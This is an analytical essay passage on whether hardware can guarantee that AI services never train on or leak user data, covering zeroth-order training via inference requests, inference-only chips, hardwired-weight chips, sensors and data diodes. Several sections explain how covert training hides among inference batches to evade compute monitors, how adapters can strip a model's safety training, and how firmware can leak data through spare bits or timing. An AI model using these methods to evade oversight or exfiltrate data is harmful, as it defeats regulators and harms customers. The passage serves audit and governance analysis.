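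MeZO still behaved like a training program in that it rewrote all of the model's weights four times per step, once for each of two shifts, once to undo the shifts and once for the update. *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs* (Li and Ding, 2026) describes a system, Infer-ZO, that avoids these rewrites by leaving the original weights unchanged and putting both the shifts and the accumulated updates into a low-rank adapter. Software for running language models already supports adapters, so each test of a direction becomes an ordinary inference request with an adapter attached.

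On Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, a training step took 92.99 milliseconds. The same forward runs without training took 91.93, so training added 1.16 per cent. In a separate test of 15 models with between 350 million and 32 billion weights, it added between 1.63 and 10.23 per cent. A machine that can do the forward runs can therefore do the training with little additional work, though a full training job still costs money because it needs thousands of forward runs.

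Infer-ZO can also train while the same machine serves customers. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, the server batched training requests together with users' requests. The users' results were identical to those produced without training, so customers could not have detected it from the answers. The server handled users' requests at about 99 per cent of the speed it reached when running other background work of the same kind.

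Li and Ding ran their experiments on Nvidia graphics processors, which can also train models in the ordinary way. Nobody has shown Infer-ZO working on a chip sold only for inference. But the chip only has to run a model with an adapter, and the loss is easy to compute elsewhere from the model's output. If an inference chip accepts adapters, its maker should explain what would prevent it from being used for training this way.

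The argument for data safety therefore fails at premise 1 if it relies on the claim that a chip "has no backward pass", even if the maker is right about the circuits.

### How good the results are

Lin and colleagues tried to choose better directions than random ones. The gradient is QHᵀ, so it can only point in directions that the layer's inputs H contain, and the forward pass already produces H. Their method, AGZO, finds the strongest direction in H and searches only there. In the table with 4,096 rows and columns, this raises the best possible similarity to the true gradient 64-fold, from 0.0002 to about 0.012, which is still small.

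The AGZO paper describes fine-tuning a model with a billion weights on six language tasks and testing it on a Huawei Ascend 910B2, a neural processing unit (NPU), which is a chip specialised for AI. The model's average score was 0.593 before fine-tuning, or 0.636 with worked examples in its prompt, and 0.709 after fine-tuning with AGZO. For ordinary training the paper gives an average of 0.738, although the six scores it lists average 0.751. AGZO therefore achieved roughly three quarters of the improvement that ordinary training did, or slightly more, depending on which average is used. The training ran on graphics processors and the NPU only ran the finished models, so the experiment is good evidence about zeroth-order training but doesn't show whether that NPU can train.

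The averages also obscure AGZO's weaker results on some tests. On WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, AGZO scored 0.567 and ordinary training scored 0.657. With a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, AGZO was behind by 0.08 on both WiC and SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage of text. It also took 20,000 training steps, compared with 1,000 for ordinary training. All of these experiments adapt an already trained model, so they are not evidence that anyone could train a large language model from scratch this way at an affordable cost.

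MeZO and Infer-ZO also limit how much a model can learn about a customer. Their directions come from a random-number generator rather than the data, so everything the model learns from the data has to pass through g, one number per step. At 32 bits per number, 20,000 steps come to 80 kilobytes, or about 13,000 words of plain text. A model trained this way could not memorise the clinic's 225 megabytes of consultations, though it could in principle learn a price list or a set of passwords. More steps or several directions per step would raise the limit. The limit doesn't apply to AGZO, whose directions depend on the data.

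Anyone who has the original model, the random seed and the training settings can rebuild the trained model from the list of g values. The list is 80 kilobytes, so it could be sent out of a supposedly sealed machine over even a very slow link.

### Chips designed not to train

Existing inference chips are poor evidence of an inability to train, because their makers wanted to make inference cheap and had no reason to make training hard. Scher and Thiergart consider a chip designed specifically to make training hard. They are concerned with international agreements that might forbid large training runs, which would be difficult to inspect because the same AI chips can do both permitted and forbidden work. If some data centres contained only chips that could not practically train, countries could keep using AI there and inspectors would have much less to check.

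Scher and Thiergart name Groq's chips, Amazon's Inferentia and Sohu, which is built specifically for transformers, as examples of chips specialised for inference. Some existing designs might already be hard enough to train on because they run operations in a fixed order and lack those needed for the usual backward pass. But they doubt that a design could hold up against a determined opponent, and say that building one that does "may prove extremely difficult or effectively impossible". An opponent could move the missing operations to other chips or replace them with approximations. Researchers would also keep inventing training methods, including some designed for these chips.

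Work since 2024 has supported those doubts. maderix and Kumaresan moved operations to another processor, and Infer-ZO replaces the backward pass with an approximation. None of these projects was an attempt to break an agreement, and a government attempting to break one would have far more money and staff.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about ordinary companies. A company usually has less skill to devote to evading a rule, is more inclined to obey the law, and employs people who might report a violation. A chip that makes training difficult could therefore be useful for domestic regulation even if a state could overcome the difficulty. This seems right, but part of the protection then comes from the law and the staff. The chip contributes by making training require an engineering project that several people would have to know about, rather than just a change of settings.

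Timing is another obstacle. Scher and Thiergart estimate that inference-only chips would take at least two years to develop and test, plus more time to manufacture in useful numbers. A treaty would achieve little if most of the world's AI chips could still train models. They also list these chips among the measures that depend on how developers build models today. A new kind of model could need different arithmetic, which would make the restriction pointless.

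The chips would do much less for data protection, because training an adapter takes so little computation, as in the laptop example. Training the adapter for the 596-million-weight model on a million tokens takes 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, about 35 million times fewer than training the laptop example's 7-billion-weight model from scratch. If a designer made a chip a hundred times worse at training than at inference, a government planning a large run would need a hundred times as many chips or a hundred times as long, which might well be enough to deter it or expose it. Someone training the adapter on that chip would wait four days instead of an hour.

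A chip can be good evidence that nobody is building a large model on it but almost worthless as evidence that nobody is training on a customer's files. To rule out training on those files, the designer would have to completely remove something training requires, such as the ability to change the weights and to attach an adapter, rather than just make training inefficient.

### When inference does the work of training

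Even a perfect barrier to training would leave a problem, because the distinction between training and inference may be becoming less useful. Ansari (2026) argues this in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 hardware measures for regulating AI. Most of these measures monitor or restrict training, on the assumption that models acquire their dangerous abilities there. But developers can now also make a model more capable during inference, by letting it compute for longer before it answers. Adapting a finished model has also become more powerful, and it typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation of the original training, so regulators would struggle to track it.

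Some programs tell training from other work by measurements such as power use and network traffic, and Ansari reports 95 per cent accuracy for one group of them. Those results come from settings where nobody was trying to hide anything, and they depend on training and inference continuing to look different. Infer-ZO's training, however, consists of inference requests mixed into the same batches as everyone else's, so a program that looked for the heavy traffic or additional memory of a backward pass would find neither.

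Li and Ding also suggest that live requests could become part of the training. A server would answer a small fraction of its users with slightly shifted weights, record their satisfaction scores, and use them to update the model. It would have to keep only the scores, not the conversations. They propose this as a way to keep models improving and haven't built it, but a customer of such a service would supply training data by using it, even though the hardware only ran inference. A contract that promises "inference only" would need to specify whether it allows this.

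A vendor can also exploit somebody's data without changing any weights. The simplest way is to save useful examples and paste them into later prompts. This helped the billion-weight model much less than training did, but larger models make better use of examples. With Qwen3-4B, Lin and colleagues found that examples in the prompt came within 0.015 of AGZO's score, or beat it, on four of seven tasks. On SQuAD the gap was still large, with 0.555 for examples in the prompt and 0.876 for AGZO. A vendor that wanted to reuse one customer's solved cases for another customer could often get most of the benefit by keeping them in a text file and adding them to prompts, without doing any training on the chip.

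## Chips with the model fixed in the silicon

A few chips do lack something training requires, because the manufacturer builds the model's weights into the circuit, where no program can change them. The best-known example is the HC1, which the Toronto company Taalas launched on February 19, 2026. It runs only Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The inability to change the weights is a by-product of a design meant to make AI faster and cheaper. Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, presents the chip in those terms in the launch announcement, *The path to ubiquitous AI*, and makes no claim about privacy.

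### How weights become wiring

An ordinary AI chip keeps a model's weights in memory and fetches them as needed. *Ankhdjet* (2026), a paper on building weights into circuits, points out that a language model needs its entire set of weights again for every token. At 16 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 8B takes up 16 gigabytes. To produce 17,000 tokens a second for one user, a chip would have to read 272 terabytes a second, which is far beyond any graphics processor. A chip doesn't have to fetch the weights if they are built into the circuit that does the multiplying.

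A chip factory prints each layer of a chip by shining light through a patterned plate called a photomask. The transistors are at the bottom, with layers of metal wiring above them. In mask ROM (read-only memory), the pattern on the masks sets its contents. The position of a wire determines which value is stored, and no signal can move the wire once the factory has made the chip.

Taalas keeps the details of its design secret, but Bajic said in an interview for The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) that a single transistor can store four bits and do the associated multiplication. To make a chip for a different model, Taalas changes only two metal layers of the design.

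Researchers have proposed other ways to fix a model in silicon. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) replaces general-purpose multipliers with circuits that each multiply by one fixed number. For example, a circuit can multiply x by 5 by shifting x two binary places to get 4x and then adding x. The paper reports that this takes about a fifth of the silicon area of a general-purpose multiplier. *Ankhdjet* restricts every weight to −1, 0 or 1, so the circuit only has to subtract an input, ignore it or add it. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) encodes the weights in the three-dimensional layout of the chip's metal wires. The paper says this reduces the cost of the masks 112-fold.

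*Exstill* (2026) describes a chip whose circuits fit one model architecture, meaning the sequence of calculations, but which loads the weights from outside. The owner can therefore install a newly trained model without buying a new chip. A vendor could truthfully call both this chip and one with fixed weights "built around the model", so a customer has to ask whether the weights themselves are fixed.

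### What stays writable on the HC1

The HC1 also contains SRAM, a fast kind of memory that programs can rewrite and that loses its contents without power. Paresh Kharya, Taalas's vice president of products, told The Next Platform that the SRAM holds the KV cache and any fine-tuning. In outline, the chip handles a request like this:

1. An ordinary processor in the server turns the customer's text into tokens and sends them to the chip.
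2. At each layer of the model, the hardwired circuits multiply the input x by the fixed weights W.
3. If somebody has loaded an adapter, the chip also calculates BAx from the numbers in SRAM and adds it to the result.
4. The chip writes the token's keys and values into the KV cache. When it processes a later token, it compares a third set of numbers, that token's query, with the stored keys. It then mixes the stored values, counting those with the best-matching keys most.
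5. After the last layer, the chip has the next token of the answer, which goes back to the server's processor.

The fixed weights are thus involved in every step of the model's arithmetic, but so are two kinds of writable data.

Taalas measured the HC1's speed at about 17,000 tokens a second per user. The public demo showed 15,000 to 16,000 on typical questions when a reviewer tried it for CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator*. The speed comes with a loss of precision, since the HC1 stores its weights in a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers, and a 3-bit number can take only eight values. Bajic acknowledges that this makes the answers somewhat worse than the same model's on a graphics processor. A contractor who worked on the compression writes in The Weekly Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* that it "clearly impacts model quality". Taalas says it needs two months to turn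 a new model into working cards.

In August 2026, AMD (2026) announced that it would buy Taalas and combine Taalas's technology with its own Instinct graphics processors. It completed the purchase in November for about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, according to NDTV Profit's *AMD Jumps 4% From Day’s Lows Even As Peers Sink*. AMD cannot change the weights in any HC1 that Taalas had already made, a protection against a new owner that a gated function doesn't give. But the planned systems would put chips with fixed weights next to graphics processors that can train models.

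### Three claims about user data

Someone selling a service on the HC1 could truthfully claim that the base model cannot absorb user data. The similar-sounding claims that the chip cannot hold user data and that nobody can adapt it to user data are false.

No conversation can alter the hardwired weights, however long the chip runs or whoever controls its software, so the function is absent in the strict sense. An auditor would still want to check that every weight is in ROM, since Bajic calls the model "largely hard-wired". Makers of other chips sometimes add a small writable memory that overrides parts of the ROM, to correct mistakes after manufacture. A memory like that could allow some weights to be overridden, and an auditor might have to image the chip to rule it out.

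The guarantee also covers only the individual chip. If a vendor keeps its customers' conversations on another machine, it can train a new version of the model on them and build that version into next year's chips. Kharya says that a custom chip in reasonable volumes costs about a hundredth as much as training a model, so the cost of new masks would not be much of an obstacle. Any personal data that a model had memorised before manufacture would be in the ROM permanently, and deleting it would require destroying the chips.

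The HC1 can be adapted to user data, because Taalas offers adapters as a feature, so the claim that nobody can do this is false. The Weekly Kaitchup notes that "frozen" doesn't mean "unchangeable". The chip calculates with W + BA, where W is the fixed weights and BA is the adapter's contribution. If a fixed weight is 0.7 and the adapter contributes −0.7 in the same place, the model behaves as if the weight were zero. An adapter cannot cancel every weight independently, since it has far fewer numbers than the model. But even the modest adapter described earlier, eight columns wide, would have about 21 million numbers if it covered all the large tables in Llama 3.1 8B. At 16 bits each, they would take up 42 megabytes, which is plenty of room for the contents of a customer's price lists and contracts.

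The vendor can train the adapter on a graphics processor and load the result onto the HC1. It could perhaps also use the HC1 for the forward runs of zeroth-order training, though nobody has demonstrated this. SRAM loses its contents without power, so the vendor has to keep a copy of the adapter somewhere else to reload after a restart. Anyone checking what the vendor has learned from its customers should therefore look at the server's disks as well as the chip.

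The chip holds a limited amount of user data whenever a conversation is in its cache, so the claim that it cannot hold any is false. The HC1 has 53 billion transistors, and the weights take up at least 8 billion of them if each weight needs one. If all the rest were SRAM, at the usual six transistors per bit, the chip would have about 940 megabytes of it. At 16-bit precision, Llama 3.1 8B's cache takes 131 kilobytes per token, so the chip could hold at most about 7,000 tokens, or some 5,000 words, which is enough for several medical consultations. The real memory must be smaller because the chip needs transistors for other things too, although a cache with lower precision would fit more tokens.

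The cache contains numbers instead of words, but this does little to protect the text. In the model's first layer, the stored value for each token depends only on that token. Anyone who can read the cache and has a copy of the model can calculate the value for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary and see which one matches. Repeating this for each position recovers the text. Meta publishes the model, so copies are easy to get.

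None of the three claims covers analyzing the data for another purpose, which a general model like Llama 3.1 8B can still do. Fixing the model restricts how someone can use the data only if the model is narrow. A chip whose circuits hold only a speech-recognition model could transcribe a consultation but couldn't assess the patient's creditworthiness.

The chip's limits also do little to protect people who use the public demo, because their words reach Taalas's servers before they reach an HC1. *AI baked into silicon*, a blog post about the launch, makes the privacy argument for future devices that would run a hardwired model locally, so that "data never leaves the device". Running the model locally removes the need to send the data anywhere, but a phone or a pair of smart glasses would still have a radio that could send it. Each HC1 card uses about 200 watts, far too much for either device.

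### A version without adapters

If a manufacturer left out the adapter memory and made sure that the cache lost its contents whenever the power went off, the buyer could defend the much stronger claim that, after a power cut, the chip holds its factory weights and nothing derived from anyone's conversations.

Leaving out the adapter memory would not quite be enough, because a writable cache could partly replace it. In prefix tuning, developers leave the weights unchanged and train artificial cache entries that steer the model. If the server could write numbers directly into the cache, a vendor could load a prefix trained on customer data at every restart. To prevent this, the chip would have to fill its cache only by processing tokens. A vendor could still save useful text and paste it into later prompts, but that text would be stored on another machine, where an auditor could read it.

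The power also has to go off, but a server can run for months without being shut down. The operator would therefore need to cut the power to the card between customers or clear the cache in some other way, which the customer would then have to verify.

Losing the cache would delay the user very little, because a chip that processes 17,000 tokens a second could reread a 7,000-token document in less than half a second. Losing adapters would matter more. A hospital could not teach the model its abbreviations, and nobody could use an adapter to recover some of the quality lost in compression. Examples in the prompt are a partial substitute, but they would take up space in a small cache.

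A large customer could instead fine-tune the model on its own documents and order chips with that version built in. The customer would get a specialised model that later conversations still couldn't change. But anything the model had memorised from those documents would be in every chip, including any the customer lost or resold.

### Resistance to tampering and the inability to patch

Fixed weights can also prevent tampering with the model. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but anyone who can change the weights can usually remove this training with a small amount of fine-tuning. On a chip without adapter memory, that attack is impossible. For instance, an intruder who took over a clinic's network could not retrain the model in the transcription box to leave out patients' allergies, but could still alter the notes after they left the chip.

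The HC1 as sold gives less protection, because an attacker could load an adapter that removes the refusals. *AI baked into silicon* suggests that this would be harder than fine-tuning a downloaded model but possible for an attacker with resources, and that the method would spread once somebody found it. The difficulty depends on who controls adapter loading, and it may not be difficult at all for a customer who is allowed to load adapters.

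Meta has published the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, so an attacker can download them and retrain the model on a graphics processor, without needing the chip. Hardwiring a published model protects the people who rely on a particular device, but it doesn't stop altered versions of the model from circulating.

A buyer might be able to extract an unpublished model's weights from the chip. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* estimates that this would cost 25 times as much as taking them from ordinary software storage. That might deter a hobbyist, but a single successful extraction would let the thief copy the weights as a file. A developer that wanted to keep its model secret would be safer leaving it in its own data centre than selling it in a million devices.

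Building a model into a chip slows its spread until somebody extracts the weights. Anyone can copy a downloaded model at no cost, but each additional HC1 has to come from a factory. *AI baked into silicon* raises the concern that a malicious group could still buy a few thousand cheap devices, get around their safeguards and use them to produce disinformation. That seems plausible, though such a group could already run downloaded models on rented computers. Hardwired chips would mainly make the operation cheaper and harder for a cloud provider to shut down.

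The developer cannot correct fixed weights either. If somebody finds a prompt that gets past the model's refusals, it will work on every chip with that model until the owners replace the hardware. The maker cannot disable a sold chip remotely unless it built in a way to do so. It may not even learn about the problem, because customers worried about their privacy want devices that run offline and keep no logs, and such devices send no reports of misuse.

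Operators can work around some flaws by filtering requests before they reach the chip, checking the answers afterwards, or adding instructions to every prompt. If Taalas or AMD runs the chips in its own data centre, it can also switch them off. But someone who owns the device and wants to misuse it can remove the filters and instructions, so these measures mainly help honest owners.

Adapter memory would allow a more thorough repair, since the developer could send out an adapter that corrects the model's behaviour. But it also lets an attacker undo the model's safety training. As a compromise, the chip could accept only adapters with the maker's digital signature. That would stop most outsiders, but whoever holds the signing key could still adapt the model, and customers would again have to trust the key holder not to load an adapter trained on the customers' data.

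The remaining option is to find the flaws before manufacture. *AI baked into silicon* calls for thorough testing before anyone builds a model into millions of chips, but acknowledges that current tests are far from comprehensive. A general chatbot is a poor candidate for this kind of chip, because people will keep finding new ways to misuse it and better models will soon replace it. Llama 3.1 8B was 19 months old when the HC1 came out. A speech-recognition model for a clinic has a narrower job that is easier to test, and the clinic could use the same version for years.

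## Sensors and links that limit what can leave

The HC1's fixed weights do not keep a conversation inside the server. A designer can do that by restricting the output, without changing the computation. If a device can send only a few bits a second, very little of what it records can leave, whatever program it runs. The argument for data safety depends on outputs not carrying the data elsewhere, and an output limit lets an engineer calculate how much they could carry.

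### The machine learning sensor

Many products contain a camera or microphone only to answer a simple question, such as whether anyone is in the room. The camera usually sends its pictures to the main processor, which runs the detection model alongside the product's other software. *Machine Learning Sensors* (Warden, Stewart and colleagues, 2022) points out that small devices rarely keep programs out of one another's memory, so any software on the processor may be able to read the pictures. To rule out spying, an auditor has to inspect all of that software, including network code from other companies, and an update can invalidate the result.

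A proposed design called a *machine learning sensor* combines the camera, a small processor and the model in a self-contained module, which passes only the model's result to the rest of the product. One example is a person detector with three pins. Two supply power, and the third carries a high voltage for as long as the model detects someone. The product's main processor has no access to the module's memory, so it cannot read the pictures.

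The module would have no network connection, and nobody could update its software after installation. The processor inside would probably support updates, but Warden and colleagues want to leave them out because a later update could undo whatever an auditor had verified. The manufacturer therefore could not repair a detector that becomes less accurate as its surroundings change. The extra processor also uses power and adds to the price, in a market where a few cents can determine which design a manufacturer chooses.

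For the processor, they suggest a microcontroller (a small computer on one chip) with no Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or mobile connection, so that an auditor can easily confirm that the module cannot join a network. They add that high confidence may also require reading the source code. The code matters because the module's program controls the output pin and could be written to send something other than "person present".

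### What two datasheets declare

In *Datasheets for Machine Learning Sensors*, Stewart, Warden and colleagues (2023) proposed a standard datasheet for these devices and filled it in for two person detectors. One was their own open-source design, the PA1. It takes a picture every second, shrinks it to 96 by 96 pixels, and outputs a single byte, a score from 0 to 255 for the model's confidence that a person is in view. According to the datasheet, the PA1 stores no data, sends no images and has no internet connection. It has had no security audit or third-party certification.

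The datasheet's parts list includes no radio, so the board has no wireless networking. The claim about storage is weaker because the board has a flash memory chip for the model and software. Flash keeps its contents without power, and different software could presumably save pictures there.

The claim about sending images is weaker still. The PA1 communicates over I²C, a common two-wire connection for sensors, at up to 100 kilobits a second, which is fast enough to send a 96-by-96 greyscale picture in under a second. Sending images is an unexposed function, because only the PA1's firmware restricts the output to one byte, and a developer can load different firmware onto the board.

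The other datasheet covers the Person Sensor, a commercial product from Useful Sensors, where Warden worked. The sensor reports how many faces it detects and where they are, and it can recognise up to eight registered people. According to the datasheet, nobody can change the firmware, and an outside firm, Kudelski Security, audited the product.

The sensor's privacy label reads "no device storage", but the settings table lists an option, on by default, that keeps recognised identities even when the sensor has no power. The parts list also includes a microphone, though the label mentions only visual data. There may be innocent explanations, since face recognition is off by default and the microphone may be unused. But a buyer who read only the label would misunderstand what the hardware can do. The datasheet names the audit but doesn't give its findings.

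Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet depends on the manufacturer's honesty and propose third-party certification. The 2022 paper had suggested developing standards with organisations such as Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety, or Consumers' Union. In 2023 machine learning sensors still had no certification body or standard, and the new suggestions were the TinyML Foundation and the International Telecommunication Union. Even a modest certification scheme would help if it required someone to compare the label with the parts list.

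### Products on sale

Companies already sell sensors with similar promises. Xovis makes people counters that use two lenses to build a depth image of a shop or station. Vemco Group's *Xovis — sensor security & privacy guide* describes a "hardware-level privacy guarantee" that only data such as counts, times and path coordinates leaves the sensor. It also describes privacy levels from 0 to 3. If an administrator can choose the level, software probably controls at least part of what leaves, so a buyer should ask what the hardware would allow out at the least private setting.

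Axis' *Acoustic sensor for audio analytics* describes a security camera microphone used to detect particular sounds. With this sensor, the camera has "no support for streaming or recording audio". That wording could mean that the function is absent or that it exists but isn't made available.

The Halo 3C, made by a Motorola subsidiary, is a smoke and vape detector for schools and public housing. Its microphones let it recognise gunshots, "aggression" and calls for help. Reynaldo Vasquez-Garcia noticed the detectors on his high school's Wi-Fi network and later got hold of one that had appeared on eBay, according to the abstract of the DEF CON hacking conference talk *Unmasking the Snitch Puck* (2025). He found that an attacker could turn it into a listening device, as 404 Media's *It Looks Like a School Vape Detector* reports. Notebookcheck adds that the detector runs on a Raspberry Pi, a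 general-purpose computer. Since that computer had access to both the microphones and the network, only software kept the sound from leaving.

A company's own software can also send more data than buyers expect. TechRadar's *This top security camera brand might be uploading photos to the cloud* reports a researcher's claim that a Eufy doorbell camera uploaded facial-recognition data to the company's cloud storage, contrary to one of the brand's main selling points. The company replied that it complied with data protection law and used the data only for notifications.

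### How much an output can leak

Suppose a device has N outputs that a receiver can tell apart. One report can then distinguish at most N possibilities, so it reveals at most log₂ N bits. A series of k reports has at most N^k different sequences, so it reveals at most k × log₂ N bits. A malicious program cannot exceed this limit with any encoding, because the receiver cannot tell apart two messages that produce the same sequence of outputs.

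A sensor that reports one byte (8 bits) five times a second can leak at most 40 bits a second. A face template, the list of numbers that a face-recognition program uses to compare faces, can be as small as 128 bytes, or 1,024 bits. If the sensor used its whole output to leak the template, it would take about 26 seconds. A greyscale image of 320 by 240 pixels, with one byte per pixel, has 614,400 bits and would take about 4.3 hours.

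The program could leak the image faster than the figure suggests by compressing it first. If compression reduced the image to a tenth of its size, sending it would take about 26 minutes. The program could also do the face recognition inside the sensor and send only the answer. Identifying one of 1,000 employees takes 10 bits, which it could send in a quarter of a second. The bound limits how much information gets out, but an attacker may want only a few bits.

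A sensor can also leak information through the timing of its output. If a sensor can only send one identical pulse every hour, it has one possible output, and log₂ N is zero when timing is ignored. But if the sensor can vary when in the hour it sends the pulse, and the receiver measures the arrival to the millisecond, there are 3.6 million distinguishable moments. Each pulse can therefore carry almost 22 bits, enough to send a face template in about two days.

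For the same reason, a one-bit output can leak data faster than a one-byte output. The pin on the three-pin detector has only two states, but if the module can change it 1,000 times a second and the main processor can read it that often, it can carry 1,000 bits a second, 25 times as much as the one-byte sensor. The leak is slow only if something limits how often the pin can change.

| Output | Most it can leak per second | 128-byte face template | 320 × 240 image |
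|---|---|---|---|
| PA1's connection at full speed | 100,000 bits | 0.01 seconds | 6 seconds |
| One bit, 1,000 times a second | 1,000 bits | 1 second | 10 minutes |
| One byte, five times a second | 40 bits | 26 seconds | 4.3 hours |
| One bit, five times a second | 5 bits | 3.4 minutes | 34 hours |
| One bit, once a second | 1 bit | 17 minutes | 7 days |
| One bit, once a minute | 1/60 bit | 17 hours | 14 months |

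These times assume uncompressed data, no overhead and, for the slower outputs, reports at fixed moments. Something other than the misbehaving program also has to enforce the rate. On an I²C connection, the main processor normally decides when to read the sensor. If only the sensor's firmware is malicious, the main processor can limit the leak to 40 bits a second by reading one byte five times a second. If the same dishonest vendor wrote the software at both ends, only the connection's speed limits the leak, and the image can get out in six seconds.

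To avoid relying on either program, a designer could put a simple fixed circuit between the module's processor and its output pin. The circuit would have its own clock, copy the processor's answer once a second and hold it until the next tick. Firmware could not speed up the circuit or shift when the pin changes. A light controlled by the sensor would come on up to a second late, which most people would accept. Updating once a minute would leak far less, but the light could then take up to a minute to come on.

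One bit a second is enough to send 84 face templates a day. However, a sensor that used its whole output to send templates would make the lights flash at random, so a careful attacker would have to send most reports honestly and hide data in the rest. The PA1's score could hide data in its last two bits, which make almost no difference to whether a person seems to be present. At five reports a second, those two bits could carry a template in under two minutes. A sensor that reported only yes or no would have no such spare bits, but the attacker could still falsify an occasional answer. The PA1's model is wrong on about a quarter of its test images, so its owner might not notice a few more mistakes.

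A bound on the output pin applies to the whole device only if the auditor also accounts for every other way data can leave the module. The PA1, for example, has a green light that comes on when it detects a person, and its firmware could blink that light to send a message to a camera across the room. A module's power consumption can also carry a signal to whatever supplies the power.

### Data diodes

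A *data diode* is a link that carries data in only one direction. The simplest design has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a light detector at the other, so the receiving end has nothing to send with. Unlike the sensor's output, the link can be very fast, because it only has to block all data in the other direction.

Militaries and industrial plants have used diodes for years, and some manufacturers have submitted them for evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of IT products. Its evaluation assurance levels run from EAL1 to EAL7. The manufacturer writes a *security target*, which states what the product must do and what conditions its surroundings must meet, and a laboratory checks the product against that document.

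van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh (2025), in *Hardware Data Diode Security Target*, describe a diode from the Dutch company Sentyron. Data arrives by fibre from the sending network, a photocell turns the light into an electrical signal, and a light source turns the signal back into light for the receiving network. The port on the receiving side cannot convert light into an electrical signal, so nothing that the receiving network sends can enter the device. The diode has no software, firmware, programmable logic or memory, and there is nothing to configure. Blocking the reverse direction is therefore an absent-function claim in the strict sense.

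Sentyron's diode is certified at EAL7, the highest level, with two additional requirements. EAL7 requires a formal model of the security policy, independent testing and a search for weaknesses using advanced methods. Hardly any complex product could pass, but a diode has so few parts that an evaluator can follow every path a signal might take.

The certificate assumes that the diode, or a set of diodes pointing the same way, is the only connection between the two networks. It also assumes that the premises meet the security requirements of the stricter network, and that nobody on the receiving side can control the diode's power supply through the network.

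The power assumption is needed because the port on the sending side is bidirectional. It emits light back towards the sending network so that the equipment there recognises a working connection. If someone on the receiving side could switch the diode's power on and off, that light would go on and off too, and the sending side could read the pattern as a message. At one switch a second, this would leak a face template in 17 minutes, even with the data path working correctly.

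An earlier security target for this product line, *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (Gedrojc, 2010), has no such assumption. Its only assumptions are that the premises are suitable and that there is no other connection between the networks, although that model also had a bidirectional port and its target level was also EAL7. The laboratory examines the product under the stated assumptions, so a buyer has to read them and think about what they leave out.

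The Danish company Arbit Cyber Defence Systems avoids the returning light by using an input port that has a light receiver and no means of emitting light, according to its *Arbit Data Diode 10GbE Security Target Lite* (2025). The threat model includes highly capable attackers on both networks. But Arbit relies on conditions outside the device, including a steady power supply, physical protection, and an installer who knows how to prevent signals from leaking.

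Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, BSI (2026), certified Arbit's diode at EAL7 in February 2026. The certificate covers only the evaluated version when used according to the guidance, and comes with no endorsement or warranty. It expires after five years because attack methods improve. Arbit has to deliver the sealed module by personal handover, which supports the assumption that the installed part is the one that was examined. In April, the Danish Defence Intelligence Service's *Approval of Data Diode 10GbE, Standard, Core and Ruggedized variants* (2026) cleared the product for information up to COSMIC TOP SECRET, NATO's highest classification.

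Other countries recognize only part of an EAL7 certification. TrustCB's *Certificate number NSCIB-CC-2300039-01.1* (2023), for the Sentyron diode, is recognized internationally only for components up to EAL2, or up to EAL4 under a European agreement, and BSI's certificate has the same limits. Owl Cyber Defense, an American diode manufacturer, partly blames this on the lack of an approved *protection profile* for diodes, a standard set of requirements for a type of product. Without one, each manufacturer defines what the laboratory tests. Owl has a commercial interest in this argument because it promotes its own success in a separate US government assessment, but BSI confirms that Arbit's security target does not follow a certified protection profile.

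A standard profile matters less for a diode than for most products because the diode's central claim, that nothing passes from output to input, is short enough to understand without one. A buyer can then concentrate on the assumptions behind the claim.

### Which way to point the diode

To keep user data confidential, the diode has to let traffic into the network that holds the data and block traffic out of it. A hospital could keep its recordings and a speech model on such a network and receive new versions of the model from the vendor without sending anything back through the diode.

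The same device, pointed the other way, protects the integrity of the sending network. A nuclear plant can export its logs without letting anyone outside send commands to its control systems. This arrangement lets all the plant's data out, so customers can't take "protected by a certified data diode" as reassurance about privacy unless they know which way the diode points.

An outward-pointing diode could still be useful on a machine learning sensor. The sensor could report results, but nobody could use that connection to change its firmware or ask it for a picture. The diode would not reduce what malicious firmware already in the sensor could send, so the designer would still need to limit the output.

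An interactive service cannot run over a one-way link alone. If a customer sends a question to a chatbot through a diode, the diode blocks the answer. Many network protocols also require the receiver to acknowledge what it gets, so one-way transfers have to use a protocol that does not, such as UDP. The sender cannot learn through the diode whether a file arrived intact, but programs can compensate by sending the file more than once or adding data that lets the receiver correct errors.

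A second diode pointing the other way would make the chatbot work again, but it would also let data leave, even if both diodes were genuine, certified models working as designed. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh rule this out by requiring all diodes between two networks to point in the same direction.

Limiting the speed of the return link helps only a little when the answers are text, because a 500-word reply takes about 3,000 bytes, enough for 23 face templates. Auditors can apply the same arithmetic to a data centre's network links, which carry much more data. For a chatbot, it is better to put the users on the protected side with the model. Doctors in the hospital could then ask questions and read the answers without anything crossing the diode, though they could still carry information out on paper or a phone.

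### Misusing the intended output

An output limit is valuable because it holds whatever the device computes, even if the sensor's chip can train models, recognise faces or run an attacker's program. An auditor who has checked the output circuit doesn't have to determine whether the chip's operations amount to training, which is difficult.

But limiting what can leave a device cannot prevent misuse of its intended output. Suppose an employer installs a person detector at every desk to control the lights, and each detector sends one bit a minute. Over an eight-hour day, that is 480 bits, or 60 bytes, per desk. This is far too little for a photograph, but if the employer saves the readings and knows who sits where, it is enough to show when each employee arrived, how long they were away at lunch and when they went home.

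Warden and colleagues anticipate worse uses, such as a sensor that alerts a repressive government when people nearby say words like "democracy" or "abortion". Such a sensor could put someone in danger by sending a single bit, without ever recording or transmitting a sentence. Sensors that classify people by ethnicity could support large-scale discrimination, and a person detector could trigger a bomb. Warden and colleagues propose datasheets and audits to guard against careless manufacturers, but they rely on investigation and law enforcement to deal with determined attackers, because anyone will be able to buy the modules cheaply or take them out of ordinary products.

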